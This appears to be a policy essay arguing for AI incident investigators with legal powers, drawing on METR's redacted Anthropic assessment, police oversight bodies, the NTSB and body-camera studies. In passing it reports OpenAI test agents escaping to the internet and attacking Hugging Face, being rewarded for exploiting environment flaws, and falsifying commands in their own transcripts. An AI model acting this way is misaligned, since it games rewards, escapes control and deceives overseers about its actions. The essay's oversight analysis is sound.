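In November, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic. No incident prompted the assessment, but it shows how much can be withheld from the public when a company controls publication, even if investigators have deep access.

Anthropic gave METR considerable access. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the AI website Bot Mutiny, reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

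METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. The omitted evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but cannot judge whether it supports the estimate. This matters because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

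Two other details bear on independence. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. One member of the METR team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts are likely to recur because the field is small and the companies hire from it.

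The redactions soon became a political matter in Britain. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In the letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White repeated the company's concern about helping other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

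Byrne (2026), replying the same day in a letter under the same title, conceded that there was a case for keeping the material out of print but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This request is harder to refuse, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns competitors, and a confidential copy would help them only if somebody on the committee leaked it. Anthropic had already accepted a similar risk when it let METR's staff see the evidence.

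The exchange shows that a company that invites an investigator controls who sees the evidence. METR had read the evidence and an elected committee wanted to see it, but METR could not share it. Anthropic may be right that publishing it would speed up a dangerous race. If so, it would be sensible to have a second reader whom Anthropic does not choose.

### When a city reviews its police

American cities sometimes commission similar inquiries, called after-action reviews, into how their police handled a major event. Charlottesville, Virginia, commissioned one after the far-right rally of August 2017, where a man drove a car into a crowd and killed a counter-protester. The city hired Timothy Heaphy, a former federal prosecutor then at a private law firm. His review also covered earlier protests that year, including a Ku Klux Klan rally in July where police used tear gas.

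Heaphy's team interviewed about 150 people and reviewed a very large number of city documents. *Independent Review of the 2017 Protest Events in Charlottesville, Virginia* became public that December, within about four months of the rally, and ran to more than 200 pages. In it, Heaphy criticised the police for failing to intervene in fights, and also faulted the police chief and the city's elected leaders.

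The city was partly reviewing itself, but its position differed somewhat from OpenAI's. A city government can order its police department to cooperate, and it answers to voters who want to know what went wrong. No one has the same role over an AI company. Its board comes closest, but the board shares the managers' interest in the company's reputation and share value. A large customer or an insurer might be a better counterpart if it made an outside inquiry a condition of doing business.

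Charlottesville also shows that an invitation binds only the organisation that makes it. The Virginia State Police had officers at the rally too, but they had not hired Heaphy. They gave him only limited cooperation, and he could not compel more. AI incidents also often involve several organisations, and an agreement with the developer does not give investigators access to the others' records. The OpenAI agents passed through a software store, a rented computing service and Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic's tests came from an outside supplier.

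Companies could remove several of these weaknesses by signing better terms before anything goes wrong. Under those terms, the investigators would set the dates, draw their own sample of the evidence, and be able to run every model involved. A second body would be entitled to read whatever the company withheld from publication. A company would find it easier to accept such terms in advance than in the week after a break-in, when it knows what the evidence contains. But it could still refuse, and the companies with the worst records would have the most reason to do so.

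## The case for an investigator with legal powers

A law can empower a body to open an inquiry and demand evidence without the consent of the organisation under review. Supporters of such statutory investigators argue that nobody else is truly independent. METR has contradicted the organisations it reviewed more than once, but only after they had given it access and agreed what it would examine.

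The argument for a statutory investigator depends on four powers: to open an inquiry, to demand records, to preserve evidence and to publish without permission. The OpenAI case suggests how the first two could help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. METR's inquiry covered neither episode, because it looked only at events from 26 June onward and excluded OpenAI's safeguards. A statutory investigator could have examined the events in May and questioned the staff who let the test continue in June.

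An investigator with legal powers could also have demanded the training records. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. One agent, told to recreate a program, used a security flaw to read the original, copied it and still received the reward. Such rewards may explain much of the attack, but METR's terms did not let it check how often agents had received them.

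OpenAI had locked away the research model, so METR could not rerun it. An investigator with legal powers could have ordered the company to keep the model usable and provide access to it. The investigator could then have published its findings without anyone's permission and sent the confidential evidence to a second reader of its choice. Its powers would also have covered the other organisations involved, such as the supplier of Anthropic's tests. Public knowledge of the Hugging Face attack now depends on what two companies chose to disclose. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, credits the companies for disclosing the attack but calls their willingness to do so "a weak foundation for a security regime".

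### Three police investigators

Ontario has had a statutory police investigator, the Special Investigations Unit (SIU), since 1990. The SIU investigates every case in which an officer is involved in a death, a serious injury, a shot fired at a person or an alleged sexual assault, even if nobody has complained. If there are reasonable grounds for a criminal charge, the unit's director lays it. Otherwise, the law requires the director to publish a report with the reasons and a detailed narrative, according to the SIU's *Director's Reports* page.

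The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) covers England and Wales and has a much wider remit. Police forces must refer their most serious cases to it, and it decides which to investigate and which to send back. It can also start an investigation without a referral. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, and misconduct panels or chief constables decide on discipline. *Civilian Review*, an online scorecard of oversight bodies, reports that the IOPC can compel chief officers to provide information and can obtain body-camera footage and personnel records.

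Since April 2021, prosecutors in the New York attorney general's Office of Special Investigation have examined every death that a police officer may have caused. They do this in place of the local district attorney, who works with the same police every day. The office can prosecute, and it must publish a report when it does not.

| | Ontario | England and Wales | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A death, serious injury, shot fired at a person or alleged sexual assault | A referral from a police force, or the IOPC's own decision | A death that an officer may have caused |
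| Evidence from officers | Witnesses must give interviews and notes; suspects need not | Witnesses must attend interviews; suspects may stay silent | A grand jury can subpoena witnesses and records; suspects may stay silent |
| Leadership | A director who has never been a police official | A director general who has never worked for the police | An elected attorney general |
| Decision on charges | The director | Prosecutors | The attorney general, usually through a grand jury |
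| Record | 361 investigations in 2024–25; charges in 17 cases | 316 investigations begun in 2025–26, from 7,088 referrals | Few charges; one was the 2024 manslaughter indictment of a New York City sergeant |

The main practical difference between the SIU and the IOPC is how many cases each turns away. In 2024–25 the SIU received 539 cases, investigated 361 and set the rest aside because they fell outside its mandate. The IOPC (2026) began 316 investigations the following year, about 5% of its referrals, and sent most of the others back to the force concerned. *I do watch police dramas* (Markson, 2026), an interview with the IOPC's director general, Rachel Watson, reports that the IOPC investigates about one referral in 22, compared with one in six in 2018. In one case the IOPC sent back, officers had injured a man's face before taking him into custody, where he later became unresponsive in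 his cell.

The IOPC concentrates on the most serious cases. Police Professional's *Custody suicides rise for second year, IOPC finds* (2026) counts 102 independent investigations into 104 deaths during or after police contact. But the IOPC has a wide remit and a limited budget, so the police still investigate most complaints about themselves. An investigator of AI incidents would probably do better with Ontario's approach, a short list of events that it must investigate. There may be only a handful of break-ins like the Hugging Face attack in a year, and a small office could investigate all of them.

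All three bodies must respect an officer's right to silence. In Ontario, an officer under suspicion may also withhold notes of the incident. An investigator of AI systems would face fewer such limits. In the United States, a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it must hand over documents that incriminate it, although its employees may individually refuse to testify.

### Whether independence changes the outcome

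There is little good evidence that independent investigators are more likely to sustain allegations against police. Terrill and Ingram studied eight American cities and found that independent offices were no more likely than internal affairs to sustain an allegation. However, only two of the cities had an independent office, and the study covered complaints, most of them minor.

Comparing rates of criminal charges in the United States and Ontario doesn't show how much difference independence makes. Ross cites a count of about 5,500 American police shootings between 2015 and 2020, of which 2% led to a prosecution. Ontario's unit laid charges in 4.7% of its 361 cases, but police firearms killed or injured people in only 18 of them. Its cases also include broken bones, car crashes and alleged sexual assaults. The two places also have different laws on force and very different numbers of armed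 suspects.

A fairer comparison would follow the same places over time. Ross notes that 16 American states have changed how they investigate police use of force, and some now require an outside agency to do it. Researchers could compare how charging rates changed in those states and in states that kept the old system. But at the 2% rate, a state with thirty police shootings a year would average fewer than one prosecution annually, so even a doubling could take a decade or more to detect.

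The IOPC's *Annual report and statement of accounts 2024/25* (2026) records that, in the organisation's own survey, 68% of the public had heard of the IOPC and 40% were confident that it did a good job. Nobody knows how confident the public would be if the police investigated everything themselves. Researchers could test whether independence affects trust by giving two groups of people the same finding about the same shooting, attributed to internal affairs in one group and to an independent body in the other.

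The case for legal powers therefore rests mostly on what investigators without them could not find out. This is a reasonable argument, but it does not show that investigators who have the powers will use them.

### How overseers are captured

An investigator with legal powers can still be captured by the profession it investigates. Critics of the IOPC usually point to its staff. In 2021 a Green peer, Baroness Jones, asked the government whether the office was less thorough because it employed so many former police officers. The minister, Lord Wolfson, replied that former officers made up 23% of all staff and 28% of those in operations, and that they did not investigate their old forces. He argued that the office needed people who knew how the police operate (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Office for Police Conduct Debate*, 2021). openDemocracy's *Revealed* later counted 192 former officers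 and civilian police employees, or 18% of the workforce. The IOPC's *Our people* page now puts the share at under 22%.

Former officers make up only a fifth of the staff, and these figures are not evidence that they are more lenient toward police. They could just as well be harder to fool. The risk of leniency is greater when investigators expect to return to the organisations they investigate, which is more likely in AI than in policing.

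Funding is probably a bigger weakness at the IOPC. The IOPC calculates that its budget fell by 25% in real terms between 2018 and 2025, while referrals rose from about 4,000 a year to more than 7,000. In May 2024 it received an extra £5 million to spend by the following March, but it could not spend all of it in time. Watson told Markson that the Home Office attaches no conditions about decisions to the funding, but that the IOPC relies on it completely. A government that wanted less scrutiny of the police could let the budget shrink without interfering in individual cases.

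### Chicago's Independent Police Review Authority

Several of these weaknesses combined in Chicago. In 2007 the city replaced a complaints office inside the police department with the Independent Police Review Authority (IPRA), which had about 80 civilian staff and a chief appointed by the mayor. City law required IPRA to investigate every police shooting, even if no one had complained.

The federal government began its own investigation in December 2015, after the city released a video of an officer killing a teenager, Laquan McDonald. According to the US Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Chicago Police Department* (2017), the city had investigated 409 police shootings in the preceding five years and found two unjustified. IPRA and the department's internal affairs bureau together sustained 1.4% of complaints between January 2011 and March 2016.

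The federal investigators and their experts, most of them current or former police, read more than 170 shooting files and found a pattern of unreasonable force, so low figures like these probably don't mean that officers seldom did wrong. They also found that the police controlled IPRA's investigations from the first hour. When IPRA's staff arrived at a shooting, they had to wait outside the tape while a police commander walked through the scene and interviewed the witnesses without recording them. At the station they sat in a separate room while detectives, union representatives and sometimes prosecutors spoke to the officers. IPRA interviewed people last and had to wait at least 24 hours to question the officer who had fired. No rule stopped the officers from comparing their stories in the meantime.

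The city's agreements with the police unions kept many complaints from getting that far. Investigators generally needed a sworn statement from the person complaining, and the city closed about 40% of complaints for lack of one. IPRA could ask for an exemption, but the head of internal affairs had to approve it. The city's two investigating bodies obtained only 17 exemptions in five years.

IPRA was itself responsible for other failures. Under its manual, investigators had to switch off the recorder whenever an officer's representative asked, and were not to record who had asked or why. Some investigators suggested justifications to officers. One asked an officer who had shot an unarmed teenager, "And you—you were in danger?" In another case, an officer shot an unarmed man in the back and said that he had pointed something at her. Within a day, IPRA had police video of him running away, but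 it accepted her account and did not mention the video in its report.

Overwork made this worse. Some investigators carried as many as 60 cases, and staff told the Justice Department that "not sustained" was the easiest finding to reach because it took less evidence and fewer approvals. IPRA also stopped investigating most Taser discharges when their number rose, although the law required it to investigate them, and ignored most shootings in which the officer missed.

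Former police officers do not seem to have been the main problem. In 2015 IPRA dismissed Lorenzo Davis, a supervisor and former Chicago police commander. Davis said he was dismissed for refusing to reverse findings that several shootings were unjustified. His superiors had accused him of bias against the police.

IPRA's history suggests that legal powers alone don't make an investigator independent. IPRA had a legal mandate, but the police reached the evidence first and the city's funding decisions limited what IPRA could investigate. An investigator of AI systems would have the same problem if it had to wait for the company to select the logs. It would need a right to copy the records itself within hours, and companies would need a legal duty to keep them.

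The Justice Department's inquiry is better evidence for giving outside investigators legal powers. The department could investigate without the city's invitation. It obtained the city's whole complaint database, drew a random sample of files and spent more than 300 person-days in Chicago. But the administration that took office a week after the report did not ask a court to enforce reforms. The Illinois attorney general sued the city instead and obtained a court-supervised agreement in 2019. By then, Chicago had replaced IPRA with a new agency.

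### Letting the manufacturer take part

Air accident investigators need the manufacturer's help, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) therefore makes the manufacturer a party to the investigation. The board's lead investigator chooses the parties, usually including the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, and assigns their engineers to groups that each examine one area, such as the engines or the maintenance records. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties help collect facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. The board can subpoena evidence that the parties do not volunteer.

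This is almost the reverse of the OpenAI inquiry, in which outsiders worked within terms the company set. But *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study from 2000, warned that the companies assisting the board often face lawsuits over the crash it is investigating, which gives them reason to influence its findings.

The board's work on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 suggests that it can control them. A panel came off the Boeing 737-9 in flight in January 2024. Boeing was a party to the investigation, but in June the board cut off its access to investigative information after the company briefed reporters on unpublished details. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* states that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and that the board attributed the accident to the company's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. The board also faulted the regulator,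 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for failing to make Boeing fix recurring problems with its procedure for removing parts.

Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the board's investigations can lead it to criticize the FAA, which the department oversees. An investigator inside the department would be judging its own colleagues. An AI board inside the agency that licenses or tests models would have the same conflict of interest. The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

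The United States tried a weaker version of this kind of investigator in cybersecurity. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and technology companies. The board could not subpoena evidence and relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Even so, in 2024 it published a severe report that blamed the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud service on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

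The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, when the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees in January 2025. The inquiry ended without a report. The department had created the board under an executive order and could dismiss its members by memo. The National Transportation Safety Board has a firmer basis in statute, but this does not fully protect its members. President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

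### What AI law gives investigators now

No AI law examined here creates anything like the NTSB. The laws mostly require companies to report certain incidents to an official body.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models on the market, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
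| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred | Due on 1 January 2027 |

A voluntary EU code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

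The EU's AI Office comes closest to being an investigator. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the European Commission can fine the company. But Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face attack probably falls under this exemption, since it happened during an internal test and an unreleased model carried out most of it. OpenAI might still have a duty because of the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had already put that model on the market. The article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI's agents reached the real world by escaping from the test.

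The gap is serious because companies run their riskiest tests before release. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. He suggests that the Commission could use guidance or the code to clarify how companies should report incidents that occur before release. This would be quicker than amending the Act, but guidance cannot create a duty that the Act excludes.

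SB 53 covers unreleased models, but only if the developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them, so a capable model that took less falls outside the law. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified commands in their own transcripts, so the attack arguably qualified, but a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that it did not.

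California's emergency office has no special power to find out why a reported incident happened. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's law will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the companies these laws cover, and they punish a failure to report or to follow a safety plan but do not fund an investigation.

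### Subpoenas and the California suit

State attorneys general have therefore turned to their older, general powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and a few weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, according to The Next Web.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit may produce more evidence than any of the AI laws, because during discovery, the stage before trial, each side can require the other to hand over documents, answer written questions and produce witnesses to testify under oath. California could ask for the training records that METR's terms excluded and question the people who kept the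 test running after the June alert.

Discovery is still a poor substitute for an investigation. A court can let the company mark evidence as confidential, so that the state's lawyers see it but the public does not. The parties may settle before a trial, and much of the evidence may then never become public. The state will also look mainly for evidence that OpenAI broke the law. It has little reason to spend money finding out why a particular kind of training makes agents ignore limits, although other developers would benefit most from the answer.

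A permanent board could take on that question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed one in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written before California and New York passed their laws. Companies would have to report certain incidents to an independent body, other people could report incidents voluntarily, and a separate agency would investigate the root causes of the most significant ones. CSET based this partly on healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a simpler rule that would require companies to publish the agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publication would let many people investigate, but it would also expose victims' data, and investigators cannot answer questions about training or staff decisions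 from a trace.

### Objections

Critics say that official investigations are too slow for AI. The IOPC completed 71.7% of its ordinary investigations within a year in 2024–25, against a target of 85%, and its annual report for that year did not reach Parliament until July 2026. The NTSB took more than 17 months to investigate the Boeing panel. An AI developer may have replaced the model several times before an investigation that long ends.

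But much of the delay comes from workload and procedure, and a body with a narrow remit can be faster. Ontario's unit closed 86.6% of its cases within 120 days. Investigators can also publish urgent findings before they finish. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes on 7 March, though its final report took until early 2026. An AI board could likewise warn other developers about a flaw within weeks and leave the harder question of cause for later.

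The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Few people can analyse the training of an advanced model, and AI companies pay them far more than a government would. The NTSB's party system helps because it lets company engineers do much of the technical work under the board's direction. The board still needs enough specialists to notice when those engineers leave something out. It could borrow some from universities, nonprofits and rival developers, although rivals have an interest in a harsh finding. Without these specialists, a board with subpoena power might be less useful than METR's three visitors, who knew what to ask for.

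Companies also worry about leaks. An investigator's files could contain passwords, unpublished research and instructions for attacks, and a government office that stored them would attract spies. The board could reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as METR did, and by making unauthorised disclosure a crime. A right to run a model where it is stored would serve an investigator nearly as well as a copy of its weights and would be much safer.

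The strongest objection is that companies might look less hard for their own failures. No law required Anthropic to run the search that uncovered its first three break-ins. If each discovery had brought a subpoena and a possible lawsuit, the company's lawyers might have advised a narrower search. A reporting duty does not fully solve this problem, because a company could still avoid looking for failures it would have to report.

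Aviation deals with the problem by keeping accident investigations separate from decisions about liability. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in suits for damages, although they can use the underlying facts. An AI law could offer similar protection and reduce penalties for a company that finds and reports an incident promptly. It would also have to require periodic searches for incidents and let the investigator test those searches with planted break-ins. The protection could not be complete, because Hugging Face and the other victims would still want compensation, and a developer would have less reason to prevent the next attack if victims could not sue.

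## What body-camera studies show about recorded evidence

A recording helps an investigation only if the investigator can learn something from it. Police departments have had more than a decade to find out how much recordings help, because many have given their officers body-worn cameras. The cameras attach to the uniform and record encounters with the public, usually once the officer switches them on.

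Supporters hoped that cameras would make officers behave better, help investigators reach the right finding after a complaint, and settle arguments by letting everyone see what happened. A camera that doesn't change an officer's behavior could still produce the evidence that decides a case. But people often treat the three hopes as one, so a trial in which officers behaved no differently can look like a failure of cameras in general.

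### Whether cameras change officers' behaviour

The trial that made body cameras famous took place in Rialto, a Californian city with 54 frontline officers. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) randomly assigned 988 shifts over a year to be worked with or without cameras. On the 489 camera shifts, officers recorded nearly every encounter and told people they were being filmed. On the other 499, they wore no cameras. Officers reported using force stronger than a basic hold, such as pepper spray, a baton or a Taser, in 8 incidents on the camera shifts and 17 on the others.

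The rate of force was therefore about twice as high without cameras, but 25 incidents are very few. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, the value that would mean cameras made no difference. If five of the 17 incidents on shifts without cameras had happened to fall on camera shifts instead, the gap would have vanished. The paper's second calculation, which used the rate per 1,000 contacts with the public, was statistically significant.

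The change across the whole department was more striking. Rialto recorded between 65 and 70 incidents of force in each of the three previous years, so a drop to 25 is hard to put down to chance. Complaints fell from 24 to 3, but two of those three came from camera shifts, so comparing shifts gives no sign that cameras reduced complaints. Either the cameras influenced officers even on days when they weren't wearing them, or something else changed in Rialto that year.

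Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial when it introduced cameras in 2015 and 2016. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 1,189 individual officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them, and followed them for at least seven months. They published their analysis plan before they had the results, which made it harder to select a favorable outcome afterwards. The officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers evidently kept to their assigned group.

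Yokum and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any outcome they measured. Their best estimate was that cameras added 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are compatible with anything from about 100 fewer to 245 more. Complaints also rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. Two of the three researchers worked for the city, which had just bought the cameras and presumably hoped for a better result.

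Ariel and a larger team then repeated the Rialto design elsewhere. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined ten trials in eight police forces, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. On average, cameras had no effect on force. Officers reported 785 incidents on shifts with cameras and 761 on shifts without them. Assaults on officers were 15% more common per arrest when officers wore cameras. But the increase came mainly from the two smallest trials, which recorded seven assaults with cameras and one without, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left those trials out.

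### Why the results differ

The average from the ten trials hides large differences, with use of force falling sharply in some places and rising in others. A second paper, *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016), grouped the trials by how closely officers had followed the recording rules. Officers were supposed to film every encounter on camera shifts and none on control shifts, but many police forces let them decide for themselves.

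| What officers did | Trials | Officers | Force incidents, camera shifts | Force incidents, control shifts | Reported change in rate of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on both kinds of shift | 3 | 160 | 76 | 140 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but followed the rules on control shifts | 3 | 315 | 123 | 72 | 71% higher |
| Ignored the rules on both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | 586 | 549 | No effect |

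The percentages come from rates adjusted for arrests, so they do not always match the raw counts. Ariel and colleagues conclude that cameras can reduce the use of force if officers have little choice about when to record. They may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Nobody assigned police forces to follow or ignore the research protocol, and a police force that can get its officers to follow it may also be better at getting them to follow its use-of-force policy. The favourable result also comes from only 160 officers across three trials, two of which had 23 and 22 officers.

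The 71% increase is even harder to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched their cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent, or that switching them on mid-argument made the suspect angrier. The first suggestion cannot explain the increase by itself. The researchers counted all force used during a shift, whether or not anyone filmed it, so choosing to film violent encounters would not raise the count.

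Some of the extra force recorded on camera shifts may reflect better reporting. The counts come from officers' own reports, and an officer who has just filmed a struggle has a good reason to report it. Ariel and colleagues assumed that officers reported force equally carefully on shifts with and without cameras. If officers were more careful when wearing cameras, every trial that relies on such reports, including those in Rialto and Washington, would make cameras look less effective at reducing force than they are.

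Complaints raise the problem of spillover, which occurs when a treatment also affects people meant to go without it. In Rialto the same officers worked shifts with and without cameras, and an officer who got used to being polite on camera might have stayed polite the next day with no camera. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) examined seven trials with this design, covering 1,847 officers. Complaints were 93% lower than in the year before, and they fell about equally on shifts with and without cameras. The researchers think the habit of good behaviour spread from the shifts with cameras to those without.

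That is plausible, but a fall on every shift could also have other causes, such as a new complaints procedure. A better test needs a comparison group of officers who have no contact with cameras. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department summary of evaluations, describes one trial with such a group. In districts where some officers wore cameras, complaints against their colleagues without cameras also fell, relative to complaints against officers in districts with no cameras. This is much stronger evidence of spillover, but it can't show whether the colleagues behaved better or the public became less inclined to complain.

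In Washington, officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together. Officers without cameras could therefore have been filmed for much of their working day, which would have made the two groups more alike. But if cameras had restrained both groups, force and complaints should have fallen across the department after the cameras were introduced. Yokum and colleagues looked for such a fall and found none.

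The researchers also considered whether Washington already had so many phones and security cameras that adding body cameras made no difference. But body cameras had no effect at night either, when other people are less likely to be filming, though the researchers had not planned this check in advance. It may also be that neither the officer nor the member of the public notices the camera in a tense moment. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) cites three studies in which most members of the public could not remember whether the officer they met had been wearing a camera.

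### Reviews of the trials

Lum and colleagues pooled 30 studies completed by September 2019. A 2025 review by Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, covers 18 American studies of all kinds of police reform. Ten of them tested cameras, so the review's estimates are not for cameras alone. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Lum and colleagues (cameras only) | Jefferys and colleagues (all reforms) |
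|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 6.8% lower (19.5% lower to 7.9% higher) | 11% lower (25% lower to 5% higher) |
| Complaints | 16.6% lower (30.0% lower to 0.7% lower) | 18% lower (39% lower to 12% higher) |

Only one of the four intervals excludes zero, and only narrowly. Cameras probably reduce complaints modestly and may reduce force slightly. Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras reduce force more where departments restrict officers' discretion over recording, but they want more research before relying on this. Their review includes some of the same trials, so it is not fully independent support for Ariel's conclusion.

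Nobody knows why complaints fall. Officers may treat people better, or people may decide not to complain when they know a recording exists. Some of those who don't complain will have had a weak case, while others may expect the department to use the footage against them. An investigator would want to discourage the weak complaints but would worry about losing the others, and a count of complaints doesn't show how many of each were lost.

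Jefferys and colleagues also estimated that a department trying a similar reform would likely see a change in force somewhere between a 35% reduction and a 22% increase. A department that buys cameras to reduce force is therefore slightly more likely to see it fall than rise. They found the largest reductions, 31% for force and complaints together, in two randomised trials where officers or departments had volunteered, although the difference between volunteers and others was not statistically significant.

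### What footage does to a complaint

The case for cameras is stronger in complaint investigations. Many complaints end as "not sustained" because investigators have only two conflicting accounts, and a recording can provide the missing evidence.

The best study of this comes from Chicago. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) used complaints from 2013 to 2020. The city introduced cameras in its 22 police districts at different times, so the researchers could compare districts that already had them with districts still waiting. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the effects of the cameras with those of other changes that affected every district at once, including the release of the Laquan McDonald video and the replacement of the city's civilian investigator.

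After cameras arrived, investigators closed significantly fewer complaints as "not sustained" and sustained significantly more. Racial differences in the share of complaints that ended as "not sustained" also faded. *The concrete effects of body cameras on police accountability* (Route Fifty, 2021) interprets this as a reduction in bias against complainants. Investigators do seem to have previously given some people's word less weight than others'. But the gap could also have arisen if some complainants had less evidence of other kinds, such as willing witnesses. Footage would then help those complainants most, even if the investigators were perfectly fair.

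The rise in sustained complaints may have another explanation. If cameras discourage people with weak cases from complaining, the remaining complaints will be stronger on average, and investigators will sustain a larger share of them without doing anything differently. Lum and colleagues found that complaints fell, which makes this a real possibility. To rule it out, researchers could give investigators old complaint files, half with the footage and half without, and compare the findings.

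The results from Washington are less encouraging. Yokum and colleagues found no significant difference between officers with and without cameras in the numbers of complaints that were sustained, not sustained or left unresolved for lack of facts. But they counted complaints per officer, while the Chicago researchers studied how investigations ended. Officers in Washington also often attended calls together, so investigators may have had footage from a colleague's camera when the officer in question had none.

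New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board also credits cameras with a large improvement in its investigations. The board, which is independent of the police, can investigate complaints, make findings and recommend action, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In the board's first study of cameras, which covered 2017 to 2019 and was reported by Gotham Gazette, investigators reached a conclusion on the merits in 76% of cases with footage and 37% of those without. They substantiated at least one allegation in 31% of the completed investigations that had footage. Many of the other decisions on the merits cleared the officer, and the board's chair wrote that footage was among the most defining evidence in those cases too.

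Cases with footage may be easier to investigate for other reasons, since an incident that produced a recording probably also produced a dispatch record and a known list of officers. Comparing all cases over time avoids this problem. In 2024, the share of complaints that investigators closed as "unable to determine" was nearly 20 percentage points below the average before cameras, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Improvements in investigation quality and use of body-worn camera footage* (2025), which summarises testimony by the board's interim director, Mohammad Khalid. Khalid attributed the improvement partly to better training.

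Footage also helps investigators identify the officers involved. Newsday reports that in the ten years before most New York officers wore cameras, the board could not identify 21% of the officers in its cases. When an officer can't be identified, the case usually cannot proceed, however convincing the complainant is.

None of these studies shows whether footage makes prosecutors more likely to charge an officer. Researchers have more often examined its use against members of the public. Yokum and colleagues found no effect on whether prosecutors pursued arrest charges. *The prosecutor's cut*, a study of 29,923 cases in Maryland, also concerns ordinary criminal prosecutions. Charges against officers are probably too rare for a single-city study to detect a change.

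Footage does not help if investigators ignore it, as Chicago's former review authority did with the video of a man an officer shot in the back. Nusret Sahin, who co-wrote the later Chicago study, says in Stockton University's *Spotlight On* that cameras strengthen accountability if internal investigators use the footage effectively.

### How viewers judge the same footage

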